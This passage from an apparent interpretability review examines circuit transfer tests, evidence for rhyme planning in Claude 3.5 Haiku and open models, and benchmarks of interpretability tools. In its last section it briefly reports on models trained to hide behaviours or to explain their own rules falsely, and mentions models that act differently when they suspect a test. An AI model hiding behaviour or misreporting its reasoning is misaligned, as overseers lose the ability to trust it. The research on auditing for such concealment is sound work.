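Transfer tests supported the same conclusion. In the largest model, circuits averaged 88% accuracy on their own band and 86% on the others. Makou and colleagues then tested the connections that looked specialized by adding those found in only one band to the connections that all five conditions shared. In the largest model, this raised accuracy by 76 percentage points on the band the added connections came from and by 73 points on the others. Across the five models, the gain on other bands was between 81% and 97% of the gain on the original band, so connections that looked specialized for rare words helped almost as much with common ones.

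Their interchange test didn't depend on the extracted circuits. They took the residual stream at the last position of one prompt, inserted it into a prompt from a different band, and checked whether the model now gave the first prompt's answer. In all but the smallest model it did so at least 94% of the time, about as often as when both prompts came from the same band. But this worked best in late layers, such as layer 21 of 24 in the largest model, when the model has probably already found the word to copy. The result is therefore good evidence that the model represents the answer in the same way for rare and common words, but weaker evidence that it finds the answer in the same way.

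The results also depend on how strict the ablation is. Many studies keep everything that a selected component sends to other components, including connections outside the circuit. Under this lenient rule, the connections shared by all conditions scored between 51% and 99%, depending on the model. When the researchers kept only the selected connections, the scores fell to between 12% and 62%. The lenient rule can make an incomplete circuit look complete, so it could also make circuits look more interchangeable than they are.

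### Could the tests have found a difference?

Finding no difference is informative only if the tests could have detected one. As a positive control, Makou and colleagues trained ten small models on a task with two rules. A token at the start of each prompt indicated whether to copy an answer from the prompt or to ignore the prompt and use a memorized table. Seven models learned both rules. In six of these, ablation confirmed that copying depended on attention heads and the memorized table on MLP blocks.

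The researchers then ran the same extraction and transfer tests on these six models. Connections specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other, with an average transfer of −6%, compared with 81% to 97% between frequency bands. Overlap was 0.79 between circuits for the same rule and 0.21 between circuits for different rules. The tests can therefore distinguish two mechanisms that use mostly different components. Alternative mechanisms in ordinary language models may share far more of their components, and the control doesn't show that the tests would distinguish those.

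Makou and colleagues calculated that the smallest advantage they could reliably detect on a circuit's own band was 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points, depending on the model. They found advantages of 1.6 to 2.9 points when they added the band-specific connections. They attribute these to the ablation method, because the advantages disappeared when they replaced activations with zeros. But zero ablation also reduced the circuits of the three largest models to near-chance accuracy, which would make an advantage hard to see. A small amount of real specialization remains possible.

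ACDC keeps or removes a connection at every position in the prompt at once, so the tests would miss a model that used the same connection at different positions for rare and common words. They would also miss differences between features inside a component, such as the different signals that reach GPT-2 small's name mover head.

Makou and colleagues again varied word frequency in a smaller study of subject–verb agreement, with broadly similar results. Connections from one frequency band gave other bands 94% to 99% of the benefit they gave their own. One of the five models showed a statistically significant advantage of 1.9 percentage points on the original band.

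### Parts that every task needs

Two circuits may also share many parts only because every task relies on the same basic ones. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) therefore measures two properties of circuits. A circuit is consistent if mostly the same parts recur across a task's prompts. It is specific if ablating it harms its own task more than ablating other tasks' circuits does.

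They studied six tasks in five models, using 1,000 prompts per task. For each prompt, they selected the 10% of units with the highest attribution scores. The task's circuit consisted of the units selected for at least half of the prompts. This method counts how often a unit is selected instead of averaging its effects, so it would have kept c in the four-connection example. But with a threshold slightly above half, it would have dropped both a and b, the connections that distinguish the two mechanisms.

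Li and Subramani measured consistency as the share of each prompt's selected units that also belonged to the task's circuit. Their specificity gap is the fall in a task's accuracy after ablating its own circuit, minus the average fall after ablating the other tasks' circuits. With EAP-IG, the results depended heavily on the size of the units:

| Units | Median consistency | Specificity gap |
|---|---|---|
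| Attention heads and whole MLP blocks | 88.6% | 0.7 points |
| Individual MLP neurons | 3.9% | 29.4 points |

Circuits made of attention heads and MLP blocks are consistent across prompts but not specific to a task. The circuits for six very different tasks, including addition and school science questions, consisted largely of the same components. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components belonged to all six circuits, and 14 of them were MLP blocks. One of the other three was a head that attends mostly to the start-of-text token, whatever text follows. Finding these shared components across many prompts reveals little about how the model does any one task.

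The specificity gap could also be small because removing so many important blocks disables the model, leaving no accuracy for a task-specific part to affect. To address this, Li and Subramani separately ablated the components that belonged to one task's circuit but not another's. Addition was the only task for which this mainly harmed the task itself, removing 95% of its accuracy and 25% of the accuracy on other tasks. For the remaining tasks, the ablation harmed other tasks about as much as the task itself, or more.

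The choice of method affected circuit overlap more than the choice of task. Circuits for two different tasks had an average overlap of 0.56 when both came from EAP-IG. Circuits for the same task had an overlap of 0.23 when one came from EAP-IG and the other from relevance patching, which estimates effects differently. Anyone comparing circuits from two studies should check that both used the same method before interpreting any difference.

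A consistency of 3.9% between neurons does not by itself show that the model uses a new mechanism for every prompt. A model could follow the same procedure on two science questions and still need different neurons, because the questions concern different facts. Scores for individual neurons on single prompts may also be noisy. Sparse autoencoder features, which one might expect to avoid both problems, were only slightly more consistent than neurons in the one model where Li and Subramani tried them.

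Their results can be consistent with those of Rai and colleagues, whose arithmetic and entity-binding circuits barely worked on each other's prompts. Rai and colleagues tested whether a circuit is sufficient by ablating everything else, while Li and Subramani tested whether it is necessary by ablating the circuit itself. Two tasks can depend on the same blocks, so removing those blocks ruins both, but each task can also need its own connections between them, so neither task's circuit is enough for the other.

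### What a transfer test settles

The evidence for several mechanisms is compatible with the evidence for one, because the researchers varied different things. Changing the order of the names changes which clues identify the right name, so a model could easily need a second mechanism. It may not need one when the words become more or less common, because the rule for copying them stays the same.

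Circuit overlap would not have distinguished these cases. The frequency-band circuits in the largest Pythia model overlapped by about 0.37 and were almost interchangeable, while the variants that failed to transfer in either direction had a median overlap of 0.45. The two numbers aren't strictly comparable because the models, methods and circuit sizes differed, but they show that low overlap doesn't establish different mechanisms. A high average score doesn't establish a single mechanism either, since the mixed circuit for arithmetic and entity binding scored well on both.

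A transfer test measures only whether the connections found on one group of prompts are enough to reproduce the model's behaviour on another. If neither group's circuit works on the other group, at least one group probably needs connections that the other does not. This inference is safe only if both circuits work well on their own prompts, and if circuits found on repeated samples of the same group work on each other's prompts. Otherwise, the transfer may have failed because a circuit was poor.

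Transfer in both directions is good evidence that the two circuits are functionally equivalent on those prompts, but the model could still be using different mechanisms. Each circuit may be large enough to contain both mechanisms, as the mixed circuit was, or the same connections may carry different information. In GPT-2 small, for example, the circuit that Rai and colleagues found for BABA prompts worked about as well on ABBA prompts as the ABBA circuit did (0.55 against 0.59), but Franco and colleagues found that the name mover head receives different signals on the two types of prompt.

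One-way transfer, the most common result among the 136 pairs, is the hardest to interpret. Rai and colleagues give two readings. One mechanism may include the other, as when a harder variant needs every step of an easier one plus some extra steps, or the mechanisms may be distinct but overlap enough for one circuit to work on both groups. Both readings fit the results from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The circuit for the first box scored 0.27 on questions about the eighth, where the eighth box's own circuit scored 0.93, but the circuit for the eighth box worked well on questions about the first.

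The cause may also lie in the circuits rather than the model. In the largest Pythia model, circuits for rare words reached 92% accuracy on common words, but circuits for common words reached only 72% on rare ones. Makou and colleagues attribute this gap to circuit size, because the rare-word circuits were larger and contained most of the common-word circuits' connections. In the agreement task, where rare-word circuits were not consistently larger, the asymmetry was reversed in four of the five models.

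Rai and colleagues gave every circuit the same share of the model's connections, so size cannot explain their one-way pairs, but the quality of the circuits can explain some of them. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the ABBA circuit scored 0.85 on both its own prompts and BABA prompts. The transfer still counts as a failure because the BABA circuit scored 0.99 on BABA prompts. The BABA circuit also scored 1.01 on ABBA prompts. The simplest explanation is that the ABBA circuit was a poorer approximation to the model on both kinds of prompt. If so, the failed transfer is no reason to think that the model processes the two kinds differently.

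Researchers can narrow down these explanations by reporting each circuit's score on its own prompts beside its score on the other group's, which would expose cases like the ABBA circuit. They could also compare circuits of equal size, over a range of sizes, to deal with the problem in Pythia. To distinguish inclusion from partial overlap, they could take the circuit that works on both groups and remove every connection the other circuit lacks. If the first circuit's mechanism includes the other's, what remains should still work on the other circuit's prompts and fail only on the first circuit's. If the first circuit handled both groups by its own route, what remains should fail on both.

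## Planning in rhyming poems, from one prompt to datasets

Between August 2025 and September 2026, five groups of researchers retested one worked example with other models, more prompts and different tools. The example comes from Lindsey and colleagues, who in March 2025 described how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a rhyming couplet. Given the first line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Haiku continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". A model could improvise such a line, choosing each word in turn and finding a rhyme only at the end, or it could plan the line by choosing "rabbit" first and then writing words that lead up to it.

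### The original couplet

The attribution graph for this couplet traces "rabbit" back to the line break after "grab it", which the model processes as a separate token. At that token, features for the sound of "it" activated features for two candidate rhymes, "rabbit" and "habit", before Haiku had written any of the second line.

The researchers then intervened on Haiku itself. When they suppressed the "rabbit" features at the line break, Haiku switched to lines such as "His hunger was a powerful habit", in which the words before the rhyme had changed too. Those words may have changed because, in the graph for the word "like", the "rabbit" features activated features for comparisons, which made "like a" more probable. In another test, the researchers suppressed both candidates and added a feature for "green", at one token at a time. This affected the final word only when they did it at the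 line break.

This is good evidence that Haiku planned this line. If Haiku had been improvising, a "rabbit" feature at the line break should not have affected whether the line contained a comparison.

The researchers also injected features for "rabbit" and "green" in a random sample of 25 poems, and Haiku ended its line with the injected word 70% of the time. If they tried both words in every poem, that is 35 of 50 lines, and sampling error alone gives a range of about 56% to 81%. The scoring may have been lenient, because one of the "rabbit" lines printed among the successes ends in "hare". The injected word could also override the rhyme, as when Haiku followed a first line ending in "light" with "Upon the meadow's verdant green".

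The 70% therefore measures how reliably Haiku ends the line with a planted word, not how often it plans a word without interference. Lindsey and colleagues also found features for planned words in about half the poems they investigated, which comes closer to measuring the latter. Haiku may plan in only half of poems, or it may always plan while the transcoder lacks features for half of the planned words. They mention both possibilities and cannot tell which is right.

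### What counts as planning

Whether another model plans depends partly on the definition. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, argue that reading a future word from a model's activations is not enough. A probe could predict the later outputs of a model that only ever counts 0, 2, 4, 6, and such a model needs no plan. Ameisen had also worked on the Haiku study, and the definition follows its example. The model must have an internal representation of a later word or concept that meets two conditions:

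- Forward planning: the representation causes the model to produce that word or concept further ahead than the next token.
- Backward planning: the representation also causes the model to write words that prepare for it.

A model that reads "The capital of Texas" may already represent "Austin", and this may cause it to write "Austin" two words later. But it would write "is" first, no matter what the capital was, so this is forward planning without backward planning.

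Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Plan?*, use the same two terms but mostly study plans to rhyme with a certain sound, such as "-ight", rather than to use a certain word. Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, had set a stricter test. A feature passes only if the later word is among those it most directly promotes. Suppressing the feature must also change the next word, change at least one word in between and remove the later word from the output.

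Suppose a model selects the rhyme sound of "light" at the line break, writes the next line to fit that sound, and selects "night" or "sight" only at the end. Maar and colleagues would call this planning, but Nainani and colleagues might not, because the model had not selected a specific word at the line break.

Nainani and colleagues gave the carrot line to Gemma-2-2B, which answered with "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit". They checked every prediction in that line, and no feature passed both parts of their test. In the circuit for "habit", they found features for sounds and features for compulsion, as in "had to grab". The features that promoted "habit" mattered only immediately before the model wrote the word. Their working hypothesis is that Gemma-2-2B improvised, combining sound and theme at the last moment.

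They could have missed a plan, because they examined only features in the output of MLP blocks and accepted a circuit once it recovered 60% of the model's prediction. The sound features they found are also consistent with the model having chosen a rhyme, but not a specific word, in advance.

The same model does appear to plan in other settings. Nainani and colleagues applied their test to 60 programming tasks that the instruction-tuned version of Gemma-2-2B solves. They found planning in 13 and improvisation in 11, and gave neither label to the other 36. In one planning case, the program had to sort a list of pairs by the second element. The model wrote a comma after the list's name so that it could add an instruction containing "1", which selects the second element. When the researchers suppressed features for "1", the model closed the bracket instead of writing the comma, and the program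 failed its test.

The 13 cases are a poor basis for estimating how common planning is. The researchers set aside ambiguous cases, such as those where the later word already appeared in the prompt, so the count may miss some planning. Some features also passed the test even though only one of the ten words they promoted most was related to the task, so some cases may be false positives. But the 13 cases are enough to show that one improvised couplet does not mean a model never plans.

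### Choosing a rhyme in advance

Maar and colleagues replaced the single couplet with 1,050 first lines in ten rhyme families, and tested 23 open models with between 1 and 32 billion parameters. To move a model from one rhyme to another, they calculated a steering vector:

steering vector = 1.5 × (mean activation for the new rhyme − mean activation for the old rhyme)

They took both means at the same token position and layer, then added the vector at that one position while the model wrote the second line. After a first line ending in "wing", for example, Gemma-2-9B normally wrote "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When steered towards "-ight", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

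Steering at the last word of the first line changed the rhyme in every model. Except in the models that were worst at rhyming, the new rhyme appeared about as often as the model rhymed without steering. Maar and colleagues conclude that implicit planning is universal and present in models with as few as a billion parameters.

This experiment alone does not establish that. The model has to rhyme with the last word of the first line, and changing the activation at that word may simply make the model treat "wing" as if it were "bright". An improvising model would then produce the new rhyme too, by looking back at the altered word when it reached the end of its own line.

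Hanna and Ameisen found very similar behavior in Qwen3 models. They tested five models, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, on 985 first lines about topics from first love to the weather. The largest model produced an exact rhyme about 60% of the time. At the end of the first line, they then suppressed the features for the original rhyme and added those from another couplet at seven times their usual strength. The models with 8 and 14 billion parameters switched to the new rhyme about 40% of the time, which Hanna and Ameisen count as forward planning.

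Their attribution graphs for the larger models show how this usually works. The ending has little influence on how the model starts its second line. A few tokens before the end, features that mark an approaching line ending activate. These cause the model to attend back to the end of the first line and retrieve the rhyme sound, which then promotes words that fit. Boosting these features near the start of the line made all but the smallest model rhyme more than two tokens too early. In a sample where every line had originally rhymed, suppressing them left fewer than 20% of lines rhyming.

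So the rhyme is available early, but the model retrieves it late. This meets the condition for forward planning but is closer to improvisation than to what Lindsey and colleagues described in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

There is less evidence that open models plan for a particular word. Maar and colleagues tried to steer a couplet towards "night" or "light", which rhyme. They shifted the probability of the chosen word by at most 20 percentage points in Gemma-2-9B and 50 in Gemma-3-27B. They suggest that planning for particular words may emerge in larger models, which would fit the result in Haiku. But two open models and one published pair of words are too few to establish a trend.

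### Shaping the words before the rhyme

If a model plans how a line will end, the earlier words should lead up to that ending. Maar and colleagues tested this by removing the first line and the last word of the second, then asking the model to complete what was left. Given only "And stood for years, enduring every", a model should produce the original word, "trick", or a rhyme for it more often if it planned the line around that rhyme.

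In all 23 models, the original rhyme came back more often than expected by chance. A shared topic could explain part of this, since a first line about a bird's wing makes a second line about birds more likely, and that line may well end in "sing". But with the same first line, lines written under steering led to the new rhyme about as often as normal lines led to the original one. Topic alone is therefore unlikely to explain the result, unless the steering vectors also carried information about the topics of the lines used to make them.

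Hanna and Ameisen got a more negative result with a different test. They kept the first line, steered the model towards a new rhyme and gave it the second line without its last word, in either the original version or one the model had written under steering. If the steered version had led up to the new rhyme, the model should have produced that rhyme more often after it, but it did so about equally often after both. Steering had changed the words of the line, and in the models with 8 and 14 billion parameters it changed them more than random sampling did, but the new words were no better suited to the new rhyme.

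The two results are compatible if the shaping is weak. Maar and colleagues removed the first line, so even a faint hint in the second line could affect the answer. Hanna and Ameisen pushed the model strongly towards the new rhyme, which may have hidden a small contribution from the wording. Running both tests on the same lines would show whether this explains the difference.

Planning over a shorter distance is easier to demonstrate. Hanna and Ameisen gave the Qwen3 models descriptions such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where the model has to anticipate "accountant" to choose "an" over "a". The two smallest models always chose "a", while the 14-billion-parameter model got more than 80% of the "an" cases right. Ablating features for the expected noun made "an" less probable, and boosting them made it more probable, even in the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models, which often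 failed without the boost.

In a similar task about how many animals remained, the small models could work out the number but still wrote phrases like "there are 1 dog", so their failures were not simply a lack of knowledge. Maar and colleagues also shifted the choice between "a" and "an" in all 23 models by steering the answer to a question.

Hanna and Ameisen found signs of planning for short phrases, a span between one word and a whole line. For instance, the largest model sometimes had an active feature for "night" before it wrote "in the night". They then boosted such features while the models continued children's stories. Even in the largest model, only about 10% of the outputs contained the target word, made sense and had wording adapted to it.

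### Where models keep the rhyme

In Haiku, the planned word was active at the line break. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, asked whether other models use this position. They tested 14 models of up to 70 billion parameters from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families, using both probes and patching.

They generated 1,200 couplets, removed the second lines and had each model write its own. They then trained linear probes on 1,000 of the couplets to predict the rhyme word from the activations at each position, and tested them on the other 200. In the largest models, probes at the line break did much better than probes at the first word of the second line. In Gemma-3 this advantage grew from 11 percentage points at 1 billion parameters to 38 at 27 billion. In Qwen3 and Llama-3 it was indistinguishable from zero up to 8 billion parameters and clearly positive in the largest model of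 each family.

For the patching, they used pairs of first lines that ended in words with similar meanings but different sounds, such as "fright" and "fear". They copied the activations at one position, across all layers, from one prompt into the other and counted how many second lines took the new rhyme. These are the results for four of the models:

| Model | Patched at the last word | Patched at the line break |
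|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |

The interventions support the probe results only in Gemma-3-27B. In the other large models, a probe can predict the rhyme from the activations at the line break, but patching that position has almost no effect on what the model writes. The information may be there merely because the line break token attends to the word before it.

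In Gemma-3-27B, Ma and Rui traced the transfer to five attention heads, which copy information from the last word to the line break around layers 28 to 30. Patching only this route changed the rhyme in 57% of lines, compared with 63% when patching the whole residual stream at the best single layer. These percentages are rough, because there were only five pairs of prompts and the 63% is an average of rates between 40% and 90%. The near-zero results in the other models are less likely to be an accident of the sample. All these results concern only the final rhyme, so they do not show whether the information at the line break shaped the rest of the line.

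Maar and colleagues reached a similar conclusion using steering, which had a pronounced effect at the line break only in Gemma-2-9B and Gemma-3-27B. Size alone cannot explain this pattern, since a 9-billion-parameter model uses the line break and a 70-billion-parameter model apparently does not.

A model may also use both positions. When Maar and colleagues blocked Gemma-3-27B's attention to only the last word or only the line break, it still rhymed and planned well. It failed only when they blocked both. Ma and Rui left the original last word in place when they patched the line break, so a model that can get the rhyme from either position might have followed the last word, which could explain the near-zero results. Blocking attention to the last word in Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B would show whether they can get the rhyme from the line break alone.

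The most direct retest of the Haiku experiment is *Planning or Improvisation?* (Jacopin, September 2026). It suppressed and injected rhyme features at one token after another in four open models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters, using publicly available transcoders. Each prompt stopped just before the rhyme word. In all seven combinations of model, transcoder and rhyme, the intervention worked at only one position, at or next to the end of the prompt. Intervening at the line break had no effect.

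At the end of the prompt, an injected feature that promotes a word can raise that word's score directly, so an improvising model would give the same result. Random features also tended to have their greatest effect there, though it was usually far weaker. A more informative test was to inject a feature at the line break and let the models write the whole line. In one set, 703 of 720 lines began with the injected word, and the rhyme at the end did not change. In Haiku, by contrast, an injected "green" appeared at the end of a line written to fit it.

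Jacopin selected features by the words they promote, so it could have missed features that represent a plan in some other way. It therefore also replaced the entire activation at the line break, in every layer, with the one from a nearly identical poem that had a different rhyme. The new rhyme appeared in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the replacement. This test did not use a transcoder, so a gap in the transcoder cannot explain the result. Ma and Rui's patching also had little or no effect at the line break in models of this size, so it is fairly safe to conclude that these small models do not store their rhyme there.

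### What a failure elsewhere shows

None of these results refutes the original case. Lindsey and colleagues made an existence claim about Haiku, and Gemma-2-2B could improvise the carrot couplet whether or not Haiku planned it. Finding improvisation in Gemma-2-2B is therefore almost no evidence for or against the claim about Haiku (the likelihood ratio is close to 1).

Models differ even within a family, as Gemma-3-12B and Gemma-3-27B do. Definitions of planning also differ, so a model that plans a sound can count as planning in one study but not in another. The tools also miss different kinds of evidence. A search for features that promote a word may miss features that represent it in another way, and patching one position may have no effect if the model can read the same information from another.

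Despite these differences, the patching results in small models would be strong evidence against a claim that all language models store a planned rhyme at the line break. The case for a plan at that position in Haiku would also be much weaker if researchers replaced its activations there with those from a couplet with a different rhyme, and its lines kept their original rhymes and wording. People outside Anthropic cannot run this test, because the model's weights are not public. They also cannot repeat the "green" experiment exactly, because, as Jacopin notes, Lindsey and colleagues did not report how strongly they steered.

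In May 2026, Anthropic returned to the example with a new method that converts activations into text. It reported that the method's output for Claude Opus 4.6 described a plan to end the line with "rabbit". According to the commentary *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say*, the prompt was the same carrot couplet and the activation came from the line break. This is weaker evidence than the interventions on Haiku, because a description of a plan does not show that the model uses the plan. The couplet had also been public since March 2025, so the newer model may have learned it during training.

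The table sets out how far the studies together support each claim about planning.

| Claim | What the studies jointly show |
|---|---|
| Planning exists | Interventions support this well for Haiku's couplet. They also support it over shorter distances in open models, as with "an" before "accountant". |
| Planning is common | Nobody has a reliable rate. Lindsey and colleagues found planned words in about half of their poems, and Nainani and colleagues found planning in 13 of 60 coding tasks, but both counts depend heavily on the tool. |
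| Planning is general across models | This depends on the definition. Steering the last word of the first line changed the rhyme in all 23 models that Maar and colleagues tested, but improvisation could explain that. Among the open models, only Gemma-2-9B and Gemma-3-27B clearly use the line break. |
| Planning grows with scale | Larger Qwen3 models are better at choosing "an" and easier to steer to a new rhyme. Use of the line break does not simply follow size. |
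| Planning shapes the whole line | The evidence is good for a few of Haiku's lines. In open models the effect is weak at most, and Hanna and Ameisen found no clear sign that the wording prepares for the rhyme. |

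## Judging an interpretability tool by discoveries or by scores

The carrot couplet is good evidence about Claude 3.5 Haiku but much weaker evidence about attribution graphs as a tool, because a tool that usually fails can still lead to a true and striking result.

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 language models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours that it rarely admits to. One model expressed scepticism about AI regulation whenever specific legislation came up. An AI agent identified this behaviour in 1 of 16 attempts when it could only chat with the model, and in 8 of 16 when it could also see features from a sparse autoencoder. Some of the features concerned AI governance and criticism of government, which led the agent to ask about AI policy. But across the whole benchmark, the sparse autoencoder helped little. Readers would overrate the tool if they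 saw only this one example, and might think it never helps if they saw only the average.

### The microscope argument

Lindsey and colleagues compare their method to a microscope, whose usefulness depends on the discoveries it makes possible. They hold that "qualitative investigations are ultimately the best judge of a method's value" because interpretability researchers are still looking for the right concepts, and many conceptual advances in biology first required a lot of descriptive work.

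This is a serious argument against relying on benchmarks too early. Whoever writes a benchmark must first decide what a correct answer looks like, and someone who had never seen a cell could not have written a test of how well a lens shows cells. Lindsey and colleagues admit that their notion of a feature is still fuzzy, so a score for finding features might reward tools that find the wrong things. They still evaluate the method more systematically in a companion paper, but they also value case studies for exposing the method's specific limitations.

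A discovery is evidence for an interpretability tool only once someone has confirmed it in another way, because a flaw in the tool can also produce what looks like a discovery. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) reports a case that meets this standard. It used the same tool that described Claude Opus 4.6 planning to write "rabbit". An early version of that model sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. On one such prompt, the tool's descriptions referred to Russian well before the reply began, and even before the word "vodka" appeared in the prompt. This led the researchers to suspect that some training examples had prompts translated into English but answers left in the original language. They searched the training data and found such examples.

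A confirmed discovery is weaker evidence for a tool if people could have made it without the tool. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) checked this for four of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' case studies. They described each behaviour to two older Claude models without mentioning the cause, and asked each model ten times for the five most likely explanations. For the Russian replies, the published cause was among the first three guesses in all ten attempts with Opus 4.1 and in six with Opus 4.5. For the other three cases, it was among the first three in at least eight attempts with each model.

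This resembles the blinded comparison that Lindsey and colleagues did not run for their own examples, and the result is unfavourable to the tool. It isn't conclusive, because whoever wrote the descriptions knew the causes and may have accidentally hinted at them. One of the four cases was planning in rhymes, which the models may have known about from training. A list of guesses also doesn't show which guess is right. But if a capable model can usually list the right cause, a tool is most useful when it helps researchers choose between the candidates.

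### The demand for fair comparisons

In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey and colleagues set a stricter standard than whether a tool leads to discoveries. They want researchers to compare their tools with the best alternatives on real tasks that nobody hand-picked. Otherwise, they argue, the field will favour methods that do well on simple tasks and in the best case, and it will neglect practical problems and the worst case. They add that such evaluations are still uncommon and that existing tools have not proved consistently useful in them.

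How good a tool's score looks depends on what it is compared with. Finding the hidden scepticism about AI regulation in 8 of 16 attempts is much better than 1 of 16, but much worse than the 15 of 16 the agent achieved with a tool that never looks inside the model. That tool has a second language model write many possible openings for the target's replies, then collects what the target writes next. Across all the models, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of attempts by chatting alone, and in 52% to 58% with the three best tools, all of which work by prompting.

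A score is also useless if it measures the wrong thing. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues train their tool by converting each description back into an activation and rewarding a close match with the original. The forum post *how robust are natural language autoencoders* describes a version that started its training from implausible descriptions. That version reconstructed activations nearly as accurately as the normal one, although 99.3% of its statements were implausible. Reconstruction accuracy therefore can't replace a test of whether the descriptions are true.

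### Predicting the effect of a prompt edit

Karvonen and colleagues built such a test from behaviour that nobody had planted. In one case, Gemma-3-27B had to explain a script containing the function randomNum(max, min). It said that randomNum(10, 2) returns numbers from 2 to 9, but the function returns numbers from 2 to 11. The parameter names had misled the model, which made this mistake in 26 of 30 answers but in only 1 of 30 after an AI agent renamed them "a" and "b".

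Their system, CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits), finds and investigates such cases automatically:

1. It collects 30 responses to each of 4,714 prompts, mostly from real conversations.
2. An AI agent picks out unexpected behaviour and tests roughly 10 to 15 edits to the prompt.
3. The system turns some of these edits into claims that the edit changes how often the behaviour occurs. A claim counts as true if the rate moved by at least 50 percentage points and as false if it moved by at most 15.

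Another agent then reads the original conversation and estimates the probability that each claim is true. In some runs it can also query a tool that reads the model's activations, up to five times per claim. The tools were a sparse autoencoder, a natural-language autoencoder of the kind that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues developed, and an activation oracle, which is a language model trained to answer questions about activations. These are the areas under the ROC curve for 1,294 claims about Gemma-3-27B, with three different models as the agent:

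| Information available | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| With activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| With natural-language autoencoder | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| With sparse autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

No tool helped any of the agents, and two made Gemini clearly worse. Karvonen and colleagues also found no benefit when they varied the number of queries, studied a second target model, or had Claude Fable 5 spend a night trying to improve the instructions. They had kept only claims with a concrete, reproducible cause, but the result was the same without these filters.

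Each tool changed between 8% and 16% of Opus's answers, so the agents were not ignoring the tools, but the good and bad changes roughly cancelled. Two cases from earlier runs show how a tool could help or mislead. In one, Gemma wrongly explained a piece of decompiled code as a trick to prevent compiler optimization. The natural-language autoencoder's descriptions repeatedly mentioned that idea but never mentioned decompilers. The agent correctly concluded that Gemma had memorized the association and would make the same mistake without the surrounding code. In the other case, Gemma had to look up a streamer's goals and chose the channel "xqc", which it had copied from a default setting elsewhere in the prompt. The tool's descriptions were about famous streamers, which persuaded the agent that the default didn't matter, although it had leaned towards the right answer without the tool. A report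 of only the decompiler case would have been true and persuasive, even though the tool didn't help on average.

The descriptions usually covered both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but almost never linked the two. Only 3 of 479 true claims came with an explicit statement of the cause. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* describes a similar weakness. When an oracle correctly explained why a reasoning model had changed course, it seemed mostly to repeat keywords from the nearby text.

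### Recovering a known rule

In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) planted the rules in their models, so they knew what a tool should find. They trained 720 versions of Gemma-2-2B to answer yes or no to descriptions with ten fields, such as a car's colour and horsepower. Each version followed its own decision tree, which used one to four of the fields. A third of the models also learned to explain their rule truthfully, a third learned to give a false explanation that named other fields, and a third learned no explanation.

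An agent saw a model's answers to 10 inputs, with or without one further source of information, and had to predict its answers to 90 others. The table gives the percentage it predicted correctly:

| Further information | No explanation learned | True explanation learned | False explanation learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| The model's own explanation | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
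| Relevance patching | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Gradients | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |

Asking the model worked best when it had learned to explain itself truthfully. When it had not, only relevance patching and gradients helped, by about 3 to 5 points. Both estimate how much each field contributed to the answer. This gain is smaller when compared with a better baseline, a simple program that took a vote among decision trees consistent with the ten answers. It scored between 76.3% and 78.5% without looking inside the model. However, the program was built with the knowledge that the rule was a decision tree, which someone auditing a real model would not have.

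Circuit tracing did surprisingly poorly, given that *Pando* tested an open version of the method behind Lindsey and colleagues' discoveries. But the transcoders came from the original Gemma, so they may have lacked features for the rules that Zhong and colleagues added later. A language model also interpreted the output without running any interventions, whereas Lindsey and colleagues spent hours on a prompt and then tested their interpretation. *Pando* is therefore good evidence that circuit tracing does not quickly reveal a newly learned rule in a small model, but weak evidence about what specialists can discover with it in a larger one.

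### What prediction scores miss

A tool can reveal something true without making predictions much better. Zhong and colleagues also scored how well the agent identified the fields in the rule, using F1, which penalizes both missed fields and wrongly named ones. For rules with four fields and no explanation, relevance patching raised this score from 34.0% to 56.7%, but prediction accuracy only from 57.2% to 60.8%. The agent learned much more about which fields the model used, but still couldn't work out the exact thresholds from ten examples.

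Some discoveries about mechanism make no difference to predictions of ordinary behaviour. Whether Haiku uses Texas as an intermediate step on the Dallas prompt, for example, matters only when someone changes the activations. Karvonen and colleagues did not let the agents intervene, because the agents had to predict the outcome of an intervention. That was reasonable for their purpose, but interventions supply most of the evidence in the best worked examples. To score knowledge of a mechanism, researchers could ask agents to predict the results of swaps and suppressions they had not seen, with and without an attribution graph.

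Prompt edits also can't settle every question people want to use these tools for. In a comment on the study's forum version, *Evaluating Explanations of LLM Behavior In The Wild with Counterfactual Experiments*, one of its co-authors called the study a fair test and a reason to think less of the tools. But the co-author had expected the tools to help most where little can be learned from behaviour, for instance when a model refrains from serious harm because it silently suspects a test. To check this by editing the prompt, researchers would have to write a convincing scenario in which the model could kill someone, which is very hard.

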